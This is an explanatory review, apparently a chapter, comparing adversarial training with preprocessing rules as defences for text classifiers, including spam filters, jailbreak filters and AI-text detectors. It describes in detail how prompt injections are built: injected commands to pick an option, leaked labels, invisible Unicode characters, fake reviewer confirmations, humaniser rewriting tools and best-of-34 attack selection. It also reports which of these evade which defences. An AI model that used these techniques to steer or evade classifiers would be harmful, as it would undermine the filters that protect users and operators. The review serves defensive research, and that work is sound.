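*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) later found a similar trade-off in a stronger model, RoBERTa, used to judge statements about tables. Training on 100, 200 or 300 altered examples improved accuracy on altered tests and lowered it on the original ones. Both this study and the 2019 one included each smaller set in the next larger one, so that a chance difference between samples could not be mistaken for an effect of size.

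### One observed attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a filter blocks jailbreaks after being given one example of an attack. The filter screens prompts before a language model answers them, and jailbreaks are prompts written to make the model give harmful answers it would otherwise refuse. The researchers took six jailbreak strategies and gave the defence one or more successful prompts from each. A second language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to imitate the observed prompts. "One example" here therefore means up to six observed attacks and about 6,000 attempted imitations.

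Retraining the filter on one example of each strategy cut the success rate of new prompts by a factor of more than 240. For unseen variants of those strategies, some of which added misspellings or a different encoding, the factor was more than 15. An attack counted as successful only if the language model gave a harmful answer, so the success rate is not quite the rate at which prompts evaded the filter. The researchers set the filter's threshold to keep the same refusal rate as before, and refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. They suspect that this result is partly due to the ordinary queries in the training data, which resembled those in the test. Retraining a filter on the ordinary queries alone would have shown how much they contributed.

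Much of the improvement came from the imitations. The average attack success rate over both kinds of test was 12% with only the observed prompts and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempted imitations per strategy. Peng and colleagues repeated the prompts in the smaller sets until every training set had the same number of rows, so the improvement came from more varied prompts rather than more rows.

In the same experiment, the retrained filter overtook a rival defence somewhere between 0 and 1,000 attempted imitations per strategy. The rival added a suffix to each incoming prompt and changed no weights, which makes it a kind of preprocessing, although it protected the answering model rather than the filter. Without imitations, it did better than the retrained filter. More imitations barely improved it, while the attack success rate against the filter fell ninefold and ended up lower than the rate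 against the suffix defence.

That crossing is not strictly a break-even number, because a language model wrote the suffix using the same observed attacks. The same applies to a second competing defence, a set of text patterns that blocked any matching prompt. With only one example per strategy, the patterns cut the success rate more than fifteenfold on familiar strategies, but they were much less effective on the unseen variants. When a defence of this kind also learns from examples, *p* depends on *n* too, and the developer has to compare two curves instead of one curve with a fixed target.

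### Whether robustness needs more data in principle

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, even for a simple model of data, learning to classify correctly under attack can take significantly more examples than learning to classify unattacked inputs. This holds for any training algorithm or type of classifier, because the limit comes from how much information the examples contain. They also found a similar gap in experiments on images. Their proof concerns the total amount of training data and does not give a break-even number for text, but it makes a slow learning curve less surprising.

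The additional data may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into two parts: whether the classifier gets the original input right, and whether its prediction stays the same when an attacker alters that input. Only the first takes a label to check. A spam filter's developer could therefore alter millions of unlabelled messages and train the filter to score both versions alike. The researchers tested the idea only on images, but if it carries over to text, adversarial training would need less labelling than a count of its training examples suggests.

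*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more training data can lower such models' accuracy on unattacked inputs. A developer who adds examples to reach the break-even number therefore cannot assume that they will also restore any lost accuracy on those inputs.

### Larger classifiers and more determined attackers

The break-even number also depends on the classifier. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights on tasks including spam filtering. Their main attack, GCG, uses the classifier's gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current classifier to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and ordinary data.

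On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the evasion rate from above 90% to below 20%. By then the classifier had access to 1,000 adversarial examples, each made to defeat the classifier as it was when the example was created. Further rounds brought the evasion rate below 5% for classifiers of every size. If a preprocessing defence left an evasion rate of 20% against this attack, adversarial training would therefore need at most about 1,000 examples to match it on those tasks.

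Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds to reach a given evasion rate, so they would also have a smaller break-even number. This did not save computation, because each round requires more of it for a larger model. The larger classifiers that began with a lower evasion rate kept that advantage during training but did not increase it, so part of their apparent efficiency comes from their lower starting rate.

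All these figures assume a fixed amount of effort by the attacker. Howe and colleagues found that the evasion rate rises smoothly as the attacker uses more computation, even after adversarial training. For every size of classifier they studied, doubling the computation used for training offset less than a doubling of the attacker's computation. But the attacker's advantage shrank as classifiers grew, and the researchers think it could eventually disappear.

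A break-even number measured against a weak attack is too low for a strong one. If 225 examples match a preprocessing defence when the attacker can make 50 queries per message, the developer may need many more when the attacker can make 5,000. Extra queries don't help the attacker against a normaliser that restores the original text, as long as the attack uses only characters the normaliser covers.

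## Why can a defence built from one attacker's examples fail against another attacker?

A defence built from one attacker's examples fits the way that attacker alters text, so it can fail when someone else alters text differently. Suppose a developer has trained a spam filter on messages in which spammers replaced the "e" in "free" with a Cyrillic letter. The attacker can then change in three ways:

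- A spammer switches to another attack family and writes "complimentary".
- Another spammer, or other software, stays within the family but uses different characters, such as a Greek "ο" in "holiday".
- The same spammer makes the attack stronger, by replacing every letter that has a look-alike or by trying 50 versions and sending one that passes.

A defence usually has the most trouble with attacks from a family it wasn't trained on, but the four families are only a rough guide. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compares two spam filters for text messages. One was trained on a minimal set of attacks that included inserted characters, and the other had full adversarial training. The first filter was at most 2.3 points behind the second on five attacks that were new to it but similar to inserted characters. It was 19.8 points behind on look-alike letters, although both kinds of attack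 change only characters.

### What low error on one attack guarantees

Training lowers a classifier's error on the kind of text in its training data. Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), proved a limit on how much higher the error can be on another kind of text. For a classifier *h* that sorts texts into two classes,

error of *h* on new texts ≤ error of *h* on old texts + D + λ

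- D measures how far the two kinds of text differ. Take any two classifiers of the same type as *h* and compare how often they disagree on the old texts with how often they disagree on the new ones. D is the largest gap that any pair can produce.
- λ is the lowest total error, old texts plus new texts, that any single classifier of this type can reach. It is large when no one classifier can handle both.

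Adversarial training on one attack lowers only the error on old texts. It doesn't change D or λ, because these depend on the two attacks and the type of classifier.

A spam filter might check whether a message contains odd characters and whether it contains a word from a list that includes "free" but not "complimentary". At first it uses only the list. After training on spam with Cyrillic letters, it flags a message that has either feature, but it can still miss spam that uses "complimentary" instead of "free".

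| Message | Odd characters | Listed word | Verdict before training | Verdict after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam with "free" | No | Yes | Spam | Spam |
| Spam with a Cyrillic letter in "free" | Yes | No | Legitimate | Spam |
| Spam with "complimentary" | No | No | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Legitimate message | No | No | Legitimate | Legitimate |

More Cyrillic examples would not help against "complimentary", because the filter cannot distinguish that message from legitimate mail. Suppose half of the old texts are Cyrillic spam, half of the new texts are synonym spam, and the rest of each set is legitimate mail. The trained filter makes no errors on the old texts but misclassifies 50% of the new ones. D is 0.5, because two filters that differ only in how they treat odd characters disagree on half of the old texts and none of the new ones. λ is also 0.5, so the bound allows an error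 of 100%.

Now suppose the filter has a third feature, whether the message contains a request to reply to claim something, and that all the spam contains this request and no legitimate mail does. λ falls to zero, since a filter that used only this feature would be right about every message. D is still 0.5, so the bound is now 50%. The filter that checks for odd characters and listed words still gets exactly 50% of the new texts wrong, because it has learned the alteration as a sign of spam, while one that checks for the request gets none wrong. Both fit the training data perfectly, so success against the new attack depends on which one training happens to produce.

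In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang trained a question-answering system on passages that ended with a misleading sentence. The system then resisted that attack well, but the training hardly helped when they moved the sentence to the start of the passage and drew its wrong answers from a new list. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), Eger and colleagues attacked text classifiers by replacing characters with visually similar ones. Adversarial training, one of the three defences they tested, did not always help against an attack that was absent from the training data.

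### Rules and training tested on held-out attacks

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, built defences from some attacks and tested them on others. Their target was Laya, an open model that reads a text and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. Software may act on the answer without anyone reading the text, so a sender can hijack the system by steering the choice.

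The researchers used 566 texts and 81 ways of altering them. The defences could draw on four known families:

- commands to choose a particular option
- "leaked" labels, which put the name of an option into the text as if it were the answer
- character noise, such as typos, Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces
- neutral filler placed before or after the text.

Another 49 alterations were held-out attacks, which the researchers used only to test the defences. They included newly worded commands, imitations of the model's own replies, claims that a reviewer had already confirmed the answer, and Unicode tricks missing from the known set. The researchers used the remaining 14 to work out which part of an attack mattered.

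An attack that aims for a particular option succeeds when the model picks that option. Attacks that change characters or add neutral filler succeed when the model stops giving the right answer. The success rates cover only texts that the model answered correctly before the attack, so they are close to evasion rates.

The researchers wrote cleaning rules using only the known attack families. The rules delete zero-width spaces, replace Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words, collapse a word repeated three times and drop sentences that match a list of typical injection phrases. Before running any held-out attack, they recorded a digital fingerprint of the code so they could later show they had not changed it. They also wrote a broader set of rules with the test families in mind. The table gives success rates against a version of Laya they had fine-tuned on 2,818 examples, 109 of which already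 contained injected instructions.

| Attacks | No cleaning | Rules from known families | Rules written with the test families in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known commands and leaked labels | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Known character noise and filler | 17.5% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| Held-out sentences | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Held-out Unicode tricks | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Held-out disguised commands | 15.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% |
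| Held-out floods of added text | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% |

The rules cut the success of known commands and leaked labels by 72%, but cut the success of held-out sentences by only 27%. A list of phrases stops a command only if the command uses one of them, so it misses the same command in other words.

The broader rules did much better on the held-out sentences and almost eliminated the Unicode tricks, but those figures are not a fair test of unseen attacks, because the authors knew which attacks to expect. They do show how much a result can depend on that knowledge. A rule-writer needs to know less about Unicode tricks than about misleading sentences, because Unicode puts invisible formatting characters in their own category, and misleading sentences have no equivalent. One rule can therefore delete all of these characters, including ones no attacker has used yet, and often restore the original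 string.

A preprocessing step that used no attack examples did about as well on the held-out sentences as the rules from known families. It renamed the options A, B, C and so on, so that an option's name in the text no longer matched any of them, and lowered the attack's success rate from 36.8% to 26.0%. However, when the attacker instead added a decoy option or edited an option's description, the renaming raised the success rate from 6.1% to 15.5%.

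For adversarial training, Khan and P started from the original Laya and added 761 altered examples to the same 2,818 examples. A control model got 761 unaltered copies instead. The table shows the control's success rates and how many percentage points each kind of training added or removed.

| Tested on | Control | Trained on commands | Trained on leaked labels | Trained on character noise | Trained on filler | Trained on all four |
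|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known commands and leaked labels | 21.3% | −20.0 | −19.2 | −3.3 | −11.5 | −19.6 |
| Known character noise and filler | 16.6% | −2.6 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −5.2 | −6.2 |
| Held-out sentences | 34.3% | −30.0 | −29.1 | −4.5 | −15.8 | −30.0 |
| Held-out descriptions and decoys | 5.2% | −3.6 | −2.1 | +0.1 | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Held-out Unicode tricks | 34.7% | −2.2 | −1.0 | −3.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
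| Held-out disguised commands and floods naming an option | 16.5% | −9.6 | −11.1 | −2.0 | −6.5 | −8.6 |
| Held-out neutral filler | 17.0% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +6.2 | −7.7 | −7.4 |

Each comparison uses only texts that both models classified correctly without an attack, so the control's attack success rate varies slightly between columns. For the model trained on all four families, the attack success rate on the held-out sentences fell from 33.4% to 3.4%.

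Training on commands worked almost as well against leaked labels as training on leaked labels did, and the reverse was also true. Khan and P conclude that the model learned to resist any sentence in the text that names an option, whatever its wording. Their control experiments support this. Before this training, a command that named no option moved Laya to the attacker's choice in only 5% of cases, while a sentence denying that an option was correct did so in 32%. Commands and leaked labels both name an option, so the held-out sentences differed less from the training examples than their wording suggests. By the division at the start of this section, they are closer to a change of author within a family than to a new family.

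Even training the model on filler that contained no instruction cut the success of held-out sentences by 15.8 points. The model may have learned to give less weight to text added to the message.

The model learned little from training on character noise, so it had little to carry over to the held-out Unicode tricks. The training lowered the success rate of character noise itself by only 5.8 points, and that of the Unicode tricks by 3.7. The likely obstacle is the way Laya splits text into tokens. Across 16 kinds of character change, the share of right answers lost rose with the number of tokens (rank correlation 0.96). The fine-tuned model lost 72% of its right answers when a zero-width space was put after every character. More varied training examples might not help if the tokens no longer resemble words.

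Combining training on all four families with the broader rules gave the lowest attack success rates in most groups. Held-out sentences succeeded 2.4% of the time against the combination, 4.1% against the trained model alone and 15.5% against the rules alone. For character changes and filler together, the rates were 9.1% for the combination, 16.0% for the trained model and 17.1% for the rules. The researchers did not test the trained model with the rules they had written only from known families, so the combined figures also benefit from inside knowledge of the attacks.

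Language models wrote and labelled all 566 texts, and the tested models were all versions of Laya with the same underlying network. Khan and P trained each hardened model only once. In a separate check, two training runs of the earlier fine-tuned model differed by 1.1 points on average. The 30-point fall for sentences is far larger than that, but the 3-point fall for Unicode tricks is close enough to it that its size is somewhat uncertain. They also wrote both the known and the held-out attacks, with at most five sentences in most families, and another author's attacks might differ more from the known ones.

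### Other rewriting tools

A paraphrase has no foreign character or injected command for a defence to detect, but there is fairly encouraging evidence that defences transfer from one paraphrasing tool to another. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) examined 19 tools that reword AI-written text, most of them sold as "humanisers" for getting past detectors. All three work for Pangram Labs, which sells AI-text detection, so they have a commercial interest in showing that detection still works against such tools.

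Researchers trained a detector partly on texts from the rewording tools whose output read best. These texts made up only about 0.68% of the training data, so the researchers repeated them 18 times. They put both human-written and AI-written essays through the tools and kept the original labels, so that rewording alone would not reveal whether a human or an AI wrote the essay. The table shows how much reworded AI text each version of the detector caught.

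| Reworded texts in training | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at the default threshold | False alarms at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| From the most fluent tools | 98.3% | 97.5% | 3.4% |
| From all the tools | 98.9% | 98.9% | 6.0% |

At the default threshold, extra training on the output of rewording tools seems to raise detection by 24 points, but it also raises false alarms more than tenfold. With false alarms fixed at 5%, it raises detection by 2.5 points. Every version caught all the AI text that had not been reworded, so the evasion rate fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. The detector was therefore already resistant to these tools before it was trained on their output, perhaps because its original training data came from many language models and kinds of writing. Masrour and colleagues excluded the less fluent tools because they raised false alarms.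 But including them did no harm at a fixed false-alarm rate, so moving the threshold might have solved the problem.

Masrour and colleagues state that the detector also withstands tools it was not trained on, but their results do not separate familiar tools from new ones. The closest test used a rewriter they made by training GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imitate reworded essays that the detector had missed. The detector caught 93.2% of the rewriter's output at the default threshold and all of it at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. This attacker was new and aimed at the detector's known weaknesses, but it was trained on output from the same tools as the detector and made no further attempts based on the result.

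In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) test transfer more cleanly. Their detector classifies texts as purely human, lightly AI-edited, heavily AI-edited or fully AI-written. They trained it on texts paraphrased with DIPPER and tested it on texts paraphrased with GPT-5.1, which they had kept out of training. The table gives accuracy on news articles for separate detectors, one for each language model that did the original writing or editing.

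| Test | GPT-4o: ordinary training | GPT-4o: with DIPPER paraphrases | Claude Sonnet 4: ordinary training | Claude Sonnet 4: with DIPPER paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrasing | 98.1% | 98.6% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| DIPPER | 77.0% | 94.8% | 67.9% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.1% | 86.9% | 49.0% | 81.3% |

Training on DIPPER's paraphrases recovered much of the accuracy the detectors had lost to GPT-5.1's, though they still scored 8 to 14 percentage points lower on GPT-5.1 than on DIPPER. Part of that gap may be because the DIPPER test set appears to include unparaphrased texts, which make it easier. Expanding the training data with texts that DIPPER had paraphrased twice made little difference on GPT-5.1. Accuracy rose to 87.2% for one detector and fell to 79.1% for the other.

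Zhao and colleagues paraphrased only the texts with some AI involvement, so the detector could have learned to treat any trace of paraphrasing as evidence against a human author. That would help on both tools, but it cannot explain the whole result, because the detector still had to tell the three AI classes apart.

### Transfer that works in one direction

Some defences look for signs of tampering in a text without judging what the text says. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) hides the most influential words one at a time and measures how far the classifier's internal representation of the text moves. The representation moved about twice as far on average for attacked texts as for ordinary ones. A small network learns from examples which patterns of movement indicate an attack.

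Tuck and Verma trained this network on one attack and tested it on others, using film and business reviews. DeepWordBug misspells words, TextFooler swaps synonyms, and BERT-Attack uses a language model to choose replacement words that suit the context. The table gives F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on DeepWordBug | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.943 | 0.875 | 0.649 |
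| TextFooler | 0.915 | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.862 | 0.875 | 0.844 |

Training on misspellings and testing on BERT-Attack gave by far the worst result. The trained network scored slightly below 0.667, which is what a program that flagged every text would score if half the test texts were attacked. Training on BERT-Attack and testing on misspellings gave a score of 0.862.

Tuck and Verma explain this difference by arguing that defences carry over more easily from a strong attack to a weak one. A misspelling may leave such an obvious disturbance that the network never has to learn the fainter one left by a well-chosen word. The bound doesn't explain the difference, because D and λ are the same in both directions and the network trained on DeepWordBug had the lowest error on its own attack, which should have given it the better guarantee. The attack family doesn't explain it either,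 since training on misspellings carried over well to TextFooler's synonyms.

They also tested an older method that measures how sharply the classifier's loss rises near a text and compares the result with a fixed threshold. Its scores stayed between 0.829 and 0.839 whichever attack it was set up on, so a change of attacker affected it less. But moving from business reviews to film reviews lowered its score from 0.913 to 0.755.

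Khan and P found the same sensitivity to new texts when they tested four warning signs of an attack on Laya. They set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on familiar tasks, but the rate rose to between 8% and 18% on an unfamiliar list of options and on texts in other languages. The best sign was how far the answer shifted when they deleted the option names from the text. It separated held-out sentence attacks from ordinary texts with an AUROC of 0.95, but scored 0.46 on Unicode tricks and filler, no better than guessing.

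### An attacker who can try many versions

An average over attacks can make a defence look safe against an attacker who needs only one of them to work. If each attack succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, then at least one of *N* succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ

With *s* = 5.3% and *N* = 34, this is 84%. Real attacks tend to fail on the same texts, so the actual figure is lower. Khan and P calculated the actual figure for 34 of their held-out attacks by picking the attack that worked best on each text.

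| Defence | Average attack | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Laya, no further defence | 23.2% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 87.0% |
| Rules from known families | 18.1% | 48.6% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| Rules written with the test families in mind | 13.3% | 31.0% | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Training on all four known families | 5.3% | 15.0% | 26.2% | 57.9% |
| Training and the broader rules | 2.8% | 9.5% | 14.7% | 34.6% |

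After training on the four known families, the average attack succeeded on about 5% of texts, but an attacker with a free choice succeeded on 58%. The rules from known families gave almost no protection against such an attacker. Only the combined defence kept that attacker's success rate well below half.

This attacker is stronger than many real ones, because the calculation assumes they can see which of the 34 attempts works best. A spammer who gets no response from a filter would have to guess. But this attacker is also limited to a fixed list of handwritten sentences, and one who used the model's weights to search for new wording might do better.

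### Scoring a defence by its worst attack

If attackers can choose, the weakest point of a defence matters more than its average. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* builds this into the way it scores detectors. Write P(D, a) for the performance of a detector D under attack a. The paper defines two scores:

- generalisability = the minimum of P(D, a) over all attacks
- accuracy = the average of P(D, a) over all attacks.

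The researchers tested defences on tweets labelled as rumour or not, using attacks that misspell words, swap synonyms, rephrase passages or mix several kinds of change. The table shows some of their evasion rates, with averages calculated from them. Lower rates are better, so the worst case is the highest rate.

| Defence | Misspelling | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Mixed | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
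| None | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% | 58% | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% | 51% | 63% |
| Clean-up by a language model | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% | 24% | 35% |
| Averaging over rewrites, one classifier | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% | 22% | 32% |
| ARDEL, five weighted classifiers | 21% | 19% | 20% | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| Averaging over rewrites, five classifiers | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 20% |

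Two of the defences have the same average, 22%, but one has a worst case of 32% and the other of 27%. The lower worst case is better for an operator facing attackers who settle on whatever works. The average is more useful when many unconnected people use different tricks, but it depends on how common each trick is, and the table gives all four attacks equal weight.

A measured worst case covers only the attacks tested. Adding a fifth attack could raise the maximum but not lower it, so the best defence's true worst case on these tweets is at least 20%, apart from sampling error.

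That defence, which is the researchers' own framework, has a language model rewrite each text several times and averages the classifier's scores over the original and the rewrites. They argue that it should work against any attack that preserves meaning, and prove that with *N* rewrites

probability of a correct verdict ≥ 1 − σ² / [(*N* + 1) δ²]

Here σ² is the variance of the score on one version, and δ is the distance between the average score and the threshold. The bound approaches certainty as *N* grows, but only if the average lies on the right side of the threshold and the classifier's errors on different rewrites are uncorrelated. The second condition is doubtful, because all the rewrites come from the same text and go to the same classifier. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

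σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / (*N* + 1)]

which never falls below ρσ², however many rewrites the system makes. The measured evasion rates are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof.

### Training on many attacks at once

Training a detector on several attacks makes it more likely that one of them resembles the next attack. In the study that reported the worst-case scores, a fuller version of the detector was trained on misspellings, synonyms and rephrasing, then tested on the mixed attack. Its evasion rate was 10.6% on the three attacks from training and 13.2% on the new one. Without adversarial training, its accuracy under attack was 3.9 points lower on the familiar attacks and 3.6 points lower on the new one, so nearly all the benefit carried over. But this is a mild test, because the mixed attack combines kinds of change that had already appeared separately in training.

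In Khan and P's experiment, training on all four families and training on commands alone both cut the success rate of held-out sentences by 30 points. Training on all four also cut the success rate of held-out filler by 7.4 points, while training on commands left it unchanged. Both used 761 altered examples, so the mixture, with about 190 per family, gave wider coverage without more data.

There may be a limit to how many attacks one classifier can resist. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical model of data, making a classifier more resistant to one type of change necessarily makes it less resistant to another. In their experiments, image classifiers trained against several attacks resisted each one less well than classifiers trained against that attack alone. On handwritten digits, a classifier trained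 against three types of change was only 50% accurate under attack. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of this to gradient masking, in which training makes the classifier's gradients misleading, so the attack used for training becomes too weak to improve the classifier's resistance much.

Some of these results may be too favourable. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from several random points, and restarts might have lowered the accuracies further.

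A spam filter could face a similar conflict. Suppose it can rely on one strong clue, a link to the spammer's website, or on many weak clues in the choice of words. One spammer might make a single large change and hide the link, while another makes many small changes and rewords the whole message. If the filter gives more weight to the link, it resists rewording better but is easier to fool by hiding the link. Giving more weight to the words has the opposite effect.

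The evidence for such a trade-off in text is slight. In Khan and P's experiment, training on character noise raised the success rate of filler attacks, which were held out of training, by 6.2 percentage points from a base of about 17%. This result comes from a single training run, and the model trained on all four attack families didn't have this weakness.

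## Is it better to protect in advance or to retrain after each attack?

Protecting in advance is better if the defence covers the attack that arrives, because it works from the first message. If the defence misses the attack, or if the developer can retrain quickly enough to stop most of the campaign, retraining afterwards is better. Developers can use both adversarial training and preprocessing either before or after an attack.

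### From a new attack to a changed system

Suppose spammers begin to alter their messages in a way that a spam filter misses. A developer who responds with adversarial training has to:

1. notice that altered spam is getting through
2. collect examples of it
3. label them, along with harmless messages that contain similar alterations
4. retrain the filter
5. test it on the new attack, on older attacks and on ordinary mail
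6. deploy the new version.

A developer who responds with preprocessing also has to notice the attack, but can often write a rule from one or two examples. The rule needs testing before deployment because it changes the text that reaches a classifier trained without it. Mady and colleagues concluded that a detector's resistance to attack depends on how well its training texts match its input. However, their best detector was trained on raw text and run on normalised text, so a developer can sometimes add a rule later without retraining.

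*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* gives times for a filter that the security company Sangfor sells to screen users' prompts to language models and the models' answers. Sangfor has automated most of the work of retraining it.

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare examples | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 training examples | 5 hours |
| A program checks the examples and selects the most useful | 3 hours |
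| The filter trains on eight graphics processors | 6 hours |
| Total | 16 hours |

Two of the six rounds in the paper needed extra training, which brought the total to about 24 hours. The same work took Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours by hand. These times exclude the wait before anyone notices the attack, the time needed to find the 30 or more examples each round requires, and the review before release.

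Noticing a new attack may be the slowest step, because a message that evades a filter triggers no alert. Sangfor's staff learn about new attacks from customers, their own tests, research papers and security forums. A program also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that differ in meaning from the training data. In Sangfor's tests, the rival filter AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when prompts look unusual, never reacted to two new categories of misinformation because the prompts looked ordinary.

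### Acting before an attack

A developer can instead act in advance by training the filter on simulated attacks or normalising a broad class of characters. Biggio and Roli recommend that designers list the likely threats, simulate them, add countermeasures and repeat the process before deployment, since reacting cannot prevent an attack that nobody has seen. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) claims only that this approach delays each step of the contest, because attackers need more time, skill and money to find a weakness.

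A defence that doesn't stop attackers can still discourage them if attacks require more effort and resources. Spammers sent huge numbers of messages as images in 2006 and 2007, and the volume later fell. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, better filters may have contributed to the fall, but image spam also took longer to produce and more bandwidth to send.

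### A 30-day example

In an example with invented numbers, spammers send 1,000 altered messages a day for 30 days. The filter would have caught all of them unaltered, but without a defence, 60% evade it. Retraining at the end of day 10 cuts the evasion rate to 5%. Preprocessing holds it at 15% for as long as it is in place.

| Defence | Calculation | Messages that evade the filter |
|---|---|---|
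| None, or preprocessing that does not cover the attack | 30 × 600 | 18,000 |
| Retraining after 10 days | 10 × 600 + 20 × 50 | 7,000 |
| A new preprocessing rule after 2 days | 2 × 600 + 28 × 150 | 5,400 |
| Preprocessing from the start | 30 × 150 | 4,500 |
| Preprocessing from the start, retraining after 10 days | 10 × 150 + 20 × 50 | 2,500 |

Retraining leaves a lower evasion rate but lets 6,000 messages through before it takes effect. To find how fast it has to be, let *T* be the length of the campaign in days, *u* the evasion rate without a defence, *p* the rate with preprocessing and *r* the rate after retraining. Retraining after *d* days beats preprocessing from the start if

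*d* < *T* × (*p* − *r*) / (*u* − *r*)

With these numbers, the limit is 30 × 0.10 / 0.55, or about 5.5 days.

The limit shrinks if spammers change their attack often. If they switch every 10 days, *T* is 10 and the developer has only about 44 hours to respond each time. An automated round like Sangfor's would meet this limit if staff noticed the attack within about 20 hours, but most manual rounds would not. This assumes that the preprocessing defence covers every new attack, which becomes less likely with each switch.

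Uncertainty about coverage also matters for a single campaign. If the chance that preprocessing covers the attack is *q*, the expected number of evasions with preprocessing alone is 4,500*q* + 18,000(1 − *q*). This is below the 7,000 for retraining alone only if *q* is above about 81%. A developer who uses preprocessing from the start and also retrains after 10 days has 2,500 evasions if the preprocessing covers the attack and 7,000, the same as with retraining alone, if it doesn't.

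The calculation leaves out false alarms and counts every evasion as equally harmful. Equal harm is a reasonable assumption for spam, but a single hidden instruction that makes an AI agent send money to a stranger could do more damage than thousands of unwanted adverts. Protecting in advance is more valuable when one early evasion can do that much damage.

### The theoretical case for reacting

Barth and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reacting to attacks can work almost as well as protecting in advance, which security experts have traditionally favoured. In their model, a defender divides a fixed budget among the possible routes into a system. In each round, the attacker sees the division and chooses a route, and the defender then learns which one. Spending on a route raises the attacker's cost of using it but never closes it.

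The reactive defender gradually moves the budget towards the routes that attackers use. Suppose spammers can use character changes, synonyms or paraphrases, and each route starts with a third of the budget. If the defender doubles a route's weight after each attack that uses it, one synonym attack raises the synonym share to 2/4, or 50%, and a second raises it to 4/6, or 67%. The other routes keep some protection, in line with Barth and colleagues' warning against overreacting to the latest attack.

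They compare this defender with one who knows the whole system and picks the best fixed division at the start. Let *B* be the budget, *E* the number of routes and *T* the number of rounds. The attacker's average profit per round against the reactive defender exceeds the profit against the fixed defence by at most

*B* √(ln *E* / 2*T*) + *B* (ln *E* + *v*) / *T*

where *v* is an average that is larger when routes are easier to defend. With 20 routes and *v* = 1, the limit is 36% of the budget after 30 rounds and 4% after 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weak for a short campaign and strong for a long one.

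Reacting can even do better than protecting in advance if the defender who plans ahead misjudges what attackers want. Suppose there are ten equally exposed routes and only one is worth attacking. A defender who can't tell which one has to spread the budget evenly, so that route gets a tenth of it. A reactive defender learns which route matters from the attacks and moves most of the budget there.

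The proof depends on assumptions that fit some text classifiers better than others.

| Assumption | Fit with text classifiers |
|---|---|
| No single attack is catastrophic | Good for spam, poor for hidden instructions to an AI agent that handles money |
| The defender sees each attack afterwards | Fair for spam, which recipients report; poor for AI-written essays, which a teacher may never identify |
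| The defender can move resources freely | Fair: a developer can change the mix of training examples, but retraining takes time and can lower clean accuracy |
| Extra spending raises the attacker's cost steadily | Poor for a character rule, which either reverses an alteration or does not |
| The contest lasts many rounds | Good for bulk spam, poor for a one-off attack |

The proof also compares the reactive defender with one who never changes the division, or changes it only a fixed number of times. An operator who normalises text from the start can keep adding rules, which makes protection in advance stronger than the version in the proof. The result doesn't show whether training or preprocessing is the better way to react.

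*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a setting closer to that of text classifiers. The developer does not know what changes an attacker can make, but sees the altered input after each successful attack, learns its correct label and updates the classifier. For some types of classifier, the paper proves a limit on the total number of successful attacks.

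A simple case shows why such a limit can exist. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate filters, one of which is right about every message, altered or not. The developer classifies each message by majority vote of the candidates and, after each successful attack, discards the candidates that were wrong. Each success removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so attackers can succeed at most nine times. A real developer has no such list, and perhaps no filter that is always right. The limit also holds only if someone notices and correctly labels every successful attack.

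### Retraining in rounds against people

Experiments with human attackers test repeated retraining more realistically, because people change their approach when a classifier improves. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) asked crowd workers to write offensive messages that a BERT classifier would accept. Workers could earn five points in a session, with two attempts at each point. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages in each of three rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. They then asked workers to write offensive replies within a conversation.

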